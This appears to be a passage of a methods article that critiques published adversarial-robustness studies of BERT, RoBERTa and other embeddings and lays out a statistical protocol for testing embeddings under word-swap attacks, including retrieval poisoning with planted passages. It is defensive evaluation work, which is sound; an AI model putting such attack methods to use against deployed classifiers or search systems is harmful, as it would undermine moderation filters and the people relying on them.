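BERT got 48% of the texts right on SST-2, about what guessing would get on a task with two labels. Fine-tuned BERT classifiers usually get well over 80% on film-review sentences, so this one had probably never learned the task. A common cause is loading BERT with a new output layer and forgetting to train it. Such a model would give both labels a confidence near 50% on every text, so almost any word swap could change its prediction. The 93.75% would then measure how easily swaps change the predictions of a model that is guessing.

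The 0% success rate against RoBERTa comes from attacks on seven texts. If the true rate were 35%, all seven attacks would still fail about one time in 20 (0.65⁷ = 0.049), so we can't rule out a rate that high. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between this result and that of Formento and colleagues, who found a 63% success rate for BERT-Attack against a properly trained RoBERTa. At that rate, all seven attacks would fail about one time in 1,000.

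A faulty set-up is more likely. RoBERTa's 35% accuracy would be worse than guessing on a two-label task. A classifier that gives every text the same label would score whatever share of the sample has that label, and no attack could change its answer. That would produce the pattern in the table, although the published figures aren't enough to confirm this explanation.

It is also unclear whether RoBERTa answered questions about Wikipedia passages, as the paper says it did. Its inputs averaged 8.7 words, the same as BERT's under the same attack and far shorter than a question with its passage. A later table gives RoBERTa's accuracy before the attack as 20%, which would mean four attacked texts instead of seven.

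The printed 93.75% doesn't match one of the paper's formulas, which divides by all the texts and would give BERT 45%. The paper also treats the 240 queries per attack on RoBERTa as extra computation required for robustness, but the attacker makes those queries. RoBERTa's computation per text does not increase, and a high query count is good for the defender.

A reader can spot most of these problems in a few minutes by checking each model's task, the number of texts attacked, and how its clean accuracy compares with random guessing.

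### How many texts a comparison needs

The phishing study's 275 altered emails are a typical sample size, and it is too small for fine distinctions. For an accuracy p measured on n texts, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The TF-IDF classifier scored 64% on 275 emails, which gives a 95% margin of error of 5.7 points either way. Its true accuracy on emails of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 70%.

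Comparing two classifiers on the same texts gives a more sensitive test, because only the texts that one got right and the other got wrong help show which is better. The two classifiers that Ahmed and Pourmoafi tested disagreed on 49 emails, with TF-IDF wrong on 24 and DistilBERT wrong on 25. If the two were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that was wrong on any of these emails. A split of 24 to 25 is as even as possible, so it gives no evidence that either is better. The split would have to reach about 17 to 32 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

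The same reasoning gives the sample size for a new test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of d, one needs about

n = 7.85 × s / d²

texts, where s is the share of texts on which exactly one classifier is wrong. In the phishing study, s was 49/275, or 0.178. For a gap of five points, n is 7.85 × 0.178 / 0.0025, or about 560 texts. If the two classifiers disagree more often, on 30% of texts, the number rises to about 940. Testing them on separate samples would take roughly 1,400 to 1,500 texts each, so using the same texts for both is by far the cheapest improvement.

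These formulas cover only the variation from which texts were sampled. The training run and the random choices inside an attack add more. Ahmed and Pourmoafi ran their experiments once, as did Formento and colleagues, while Li and colleagues repeated theirs with five random seeds. With ten planted passages on MS MARCO, their attack on Contriever succeeded for 49.0% of queries on average, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points between seeds. Two single runs of that experiment would typically differ by about ten points, so a ten-point gap between two embeddings, each tested once, would be little evidence that one is more robust.

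### The test, step by step

Suppose a team has to choose among four pre-trained embeddings for a moderation filter. It takes 600 test texts from each of three data sets.

1. Fix the task and the classifier first. The task should be the one the filter will do, with texts of the length it will see. A single linear layer is a good default classifier, because it leaves most of the work to the embedding.

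2. Swap only the embedding, meaning everything from the raw text to the finished vector. The training texts, the labels and the type of classifier stay the same. The strength of the penalty on large weights is an exception. The team should tune it for each embedding on separate validation texts, since vectors differ in scale and a fixed penalty would favour some of them. TF-IDF belongs in the test as a cheap baseline.

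3. Run each embedding frozen and then fine-tuned. The frozen run shows what the embedding contributes, and the fine-tuned run is closer to what most teams deploy. TF-IDF has nothing to fine-tune in this sense, so it gets one run. Any classifier that does no better than guessing on clean texts needs fixing before anyone attacks it.

4. Write one list of permitted replacements for each word and use it against every embedding, with the same number of queries per word. One list should come from a dictionary such as WordNet and another from counter-fitted vectors. The vocabularies behind such lists matter. According to Formento and colleagues, the counter-fitted set has 65,713 words, of which BERT's tokenizer stores only 20,994 whole and GloVe has 62,951. Words that one embedding lacks should stay in the lists, as a real attacker could use them.

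5. Attack every classifier directly, then test every classifier on the texts that fooled the others. The second part costs almost nothing, since it takes one prediction per text. The transferred score should count only texts that the tested classifier got right before the changes, and it should leave out texts made against other copies of the same embedding.

6. Plot accuracy against the share of words changed. A greedy attack that swaps one word at a time needs only one run for this, without a cap, as long as the program records how many words it had changed when each label flipped. The height of the curve at 10% is then the share of all texts that the classifier still gets right when the attacker may change up to a tenth of the words. If two curves cross, the better embedding depends on how much rewording the attacker's readers will tolerate, and no single number can replace the plot.

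7. Have people read a random sample of the successful attacks on each embedding, without knowing which embedding each came from, and give each text a label. Suppose a classifier gets 540 of 600 texts right, the attack fools it on 400 of those, and readers reject 40 of a sample of 100 because the right label has changed. About 240 of the 400 successes are then real, and the accuracy under attack is (540 − 240)/600, or 50%, instead of 23%. The sample of 100 leaves a margin of about six points either way. The 50% is also somewhat generous to the classifier, since an attack that produced a bad text might have found a good one with more searching. A language model can sort the texts first, as GPT-4o did for *LBA*, but its labels need checking against the readers' labels.

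8. Repeat the training and the attack with at least three random seeds, and report the spread. If two embeddings are closer together than one embedding's own runs, the honest result is a tie.

9. Pool the data sets with a model that accounts for their differences.

With three seeds, the first eight steps require training 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 classifiers. Attacking each classifier on 600 texts with each of two candidate lists takes 86,400 attacks, or about 26 million predictions at around 300 queries per attack. A team can manage this on its own machines for small embeddings. If a hosted embedding is priced per text, the team could test one seed and one data set first and drop any embedding that is clearly behind.

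Pooling the texts is necessary because averaging accuracy across data sets can reverse the ranking of two embeddings. Suppose embedding A keeps 60% accuracy under attack on a data set of 1,000 sentences and 20% on a data set of 100 reviews, while B keeps 50% and 40%. A has the higher accuracy over all 1,100 texts, 56% to 49%, but B has the higher average across the two data sets, 45% to 40%.

Li and colleagues faced this problem when they compared search embeddings on 30 data sets with between 43 and 10,000 queries each. ReasonEmbed had the best score on 9 of 12 collections that need reasoning, but scored 48.5 on a collection of duplicate questions, where the other five language-model embeddings scored between 81.0 and 90.2. They used a linear mixed-effects model, which splits each score into parts:

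score = baseline + embedding + type of task + (embedding × type of task) + data set + query + error

The terms for the embedding and the type of task are the effects they wanted to estimate. The terms for the data set and the query are random effects, which account for how hard each data set and query is for all embeddings. The model then estimates each embedding's score on a data set of average difficulty. They applied this method to scores on unaltered queries, not to their robustness tests, but it can be used for those too.

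For an attack test, the model needs two changes. First, each text is classified either correctly or incorrectly, so the model should predict the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of a score. Second, it needs a random term for each combination of embedding and data set. Without that term, the model assumes that the gap between A and B is the same on every data set of the same type. In the example, the 1,000 sentences would then dominate the estimate, and the result would favour A with too much confidence. With the term, A's 10-point lead on one data set and B's 20-point lead on the other count as two conflicting pieces of evidence, and the range for the overall gap is far too wide to name a winner. Adding texts to those two data sets can't settle the disagreement, so a team with time for more testing should add another data set first.
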